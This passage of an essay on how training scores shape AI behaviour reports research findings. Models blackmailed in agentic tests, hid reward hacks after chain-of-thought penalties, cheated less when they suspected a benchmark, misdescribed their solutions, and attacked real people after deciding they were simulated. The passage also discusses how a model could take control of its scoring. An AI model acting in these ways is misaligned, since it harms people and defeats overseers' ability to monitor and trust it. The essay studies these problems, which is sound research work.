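But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

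A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. The model itself had nothing to gain and no actions to take. About 3 million tokens of this advice matched 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best on an older version of the audits. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

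The unfamiliar format of the advice examples does not explain their success. To make them, an AI model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the reasons therefore seems to have mattered most, and the format made it harder for the model to succeed by learning what the test looked like. (The audits are also scores, of course, and a model could have faults that neither they nor the dilemmas reveal.)

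Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model misbehaved because its earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when it worked as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including fiction about dangerous machines. The model behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the theory of task ecologies, which holds that training leaves a model's behaviour undetermined in contexts that never affect the loss.

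### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Google discovered by accident what can happen when a score covers a model's description of its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which developers often read to check what a model is doing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

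During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but solutions with features typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the typical features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking terms is therefore misleading even about how many hacks the model disclosed.

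Google analysed one small run that was not part of any released model. However, in a comparable run where the scorer no longer received the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

In the simulated market that charged agents for tokens, accuracy collapsed because it was correlated with a trait that cost money. Here the score was reduced for talk of hacking, but hacks could still earn rewards, so training separated hacking from the talk that had previously accompanied it. Developers had relied on that connection to find hacks, so penalizing the talk made the reasoning less useful as evidence.

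### Models that recognise tests

A model can also treat tests differently from real work if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on how easily people can monitor AI agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

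A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is or acting on the thought. Anthropic's figure for the same model comes closer to measuring an effect. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and another model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found strong signs that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

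In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Someone who tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence in the prompt would underestimate its cheating on this task almost fivefold.

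The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It suggests that Fable 5.2's good results on most such traps may not generalize far beyond them. The model still exploited a flawed grader on a different coding task that had not been built as a trap. It appeared to misdescribe its solutions and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did.

Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

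Suspicion of a test was associated with restraint in peralice's experiment, but in AISI's it was used as an excuse for bad behaviour. A developer therefore cannot correct test results by assuming that models behave better when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

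### Cues and keepers

Animals and plants can also succeed by tracking whoever judges them. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof, for which he received food. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans had learned no arithmetic and stopped tapping when the questioner's posture relaxed slightly at the right number. Hans could not give the answer when the questioner didn't know it.

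Selection over many generations can have the same effect. Rice farmers pull up the weeds they recognise, and as a result a form of barnyard grass has come to look like young rice. Its appearance reflects what farmers can see, though the grass did not become rice or learn anything about farmers. Rye also began as a weed, in fields of wheat, but farmers' methods favoured plants with larger seeds and tougher stalks, and it became worth growing as a crop. Sometimes a weed can pass every check only by becoming a good crop.

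So organisms, like AI models, may not learn what their keeper wants them to. But a model only has to score well with its evaluators, while an organism faces other pressures too. Barnyard grass that every farmer mistakes for the crop must still survive floods, insects and cold.

### Varied, hidden and real-world scoring

Using several judges brings a model's situation closer to the plant's, provided the judges have different weaknesses. If each of three judges misses one in ten wrong programs and their errors are independent, only one wrong program in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same programs, one in ten still gets through. OpenAI's two checks on GPT-4o were close to the second case because both measured users' approval.

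Separate habits for each kind of reward are also less useful when tasks vary, because a model that relies on them does badly when it meets a new kind. Training then favours a motive that works across all the tasks. That motive may be the wish to do each task well, but wanting reward works across them too. Varied tasks therefore encourage a model to learn more about the world without ensuring that it will use the knowledge as its developers intend.

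Hidden scoring uses tests that play no part in training, like the audits in Kutasov and colleagues' work. It can reveal a hack that the training score rewards. It becomes less useful as developers reuse the tests, because each time they change the training and keep the model that scores better on them, the tests help shape the model. Hidden scoring also depends on the model treating the tests like ordinary work, which is doubtful if the model considers in nearly every run that it might be in a test.

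Scoring a model on real use solves part of this problem, because the model then earns its score in the situations that matter. Redwood Research points out that developers might train models throughout deployment, so that even a model that pursued only reward would have reason to behave well there. But most judgements of real work come from users and reviewers, who can also be fooled. Developers could wait for results that nobody can fake, such as whether a program still works after a year, but this is slow, and any failures in the meantime harm other people.

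Longer scoring periods bring a further danger. A model that pursues reward on a ten-minute task gains little from power over its developers. If the score covers a deployment lasting months, taking control of the scoring becomes a more practical way to raise it. Long tasks that require an agent to know its environment precisely can therefore also give a misaligned agent more opportunity to misuse that knowledge.

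Developers could weigh these options better if they could measure which parts of training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework aims to replace qualitative arguments about selection in reinforcement learning with measured pressures, roughly as the Price equation does for breeding. But researchers must be able to recognise a trait to measure how common it is, and the hacks that Google's model stopped mentioning are harder to recognise than the ones it still described.
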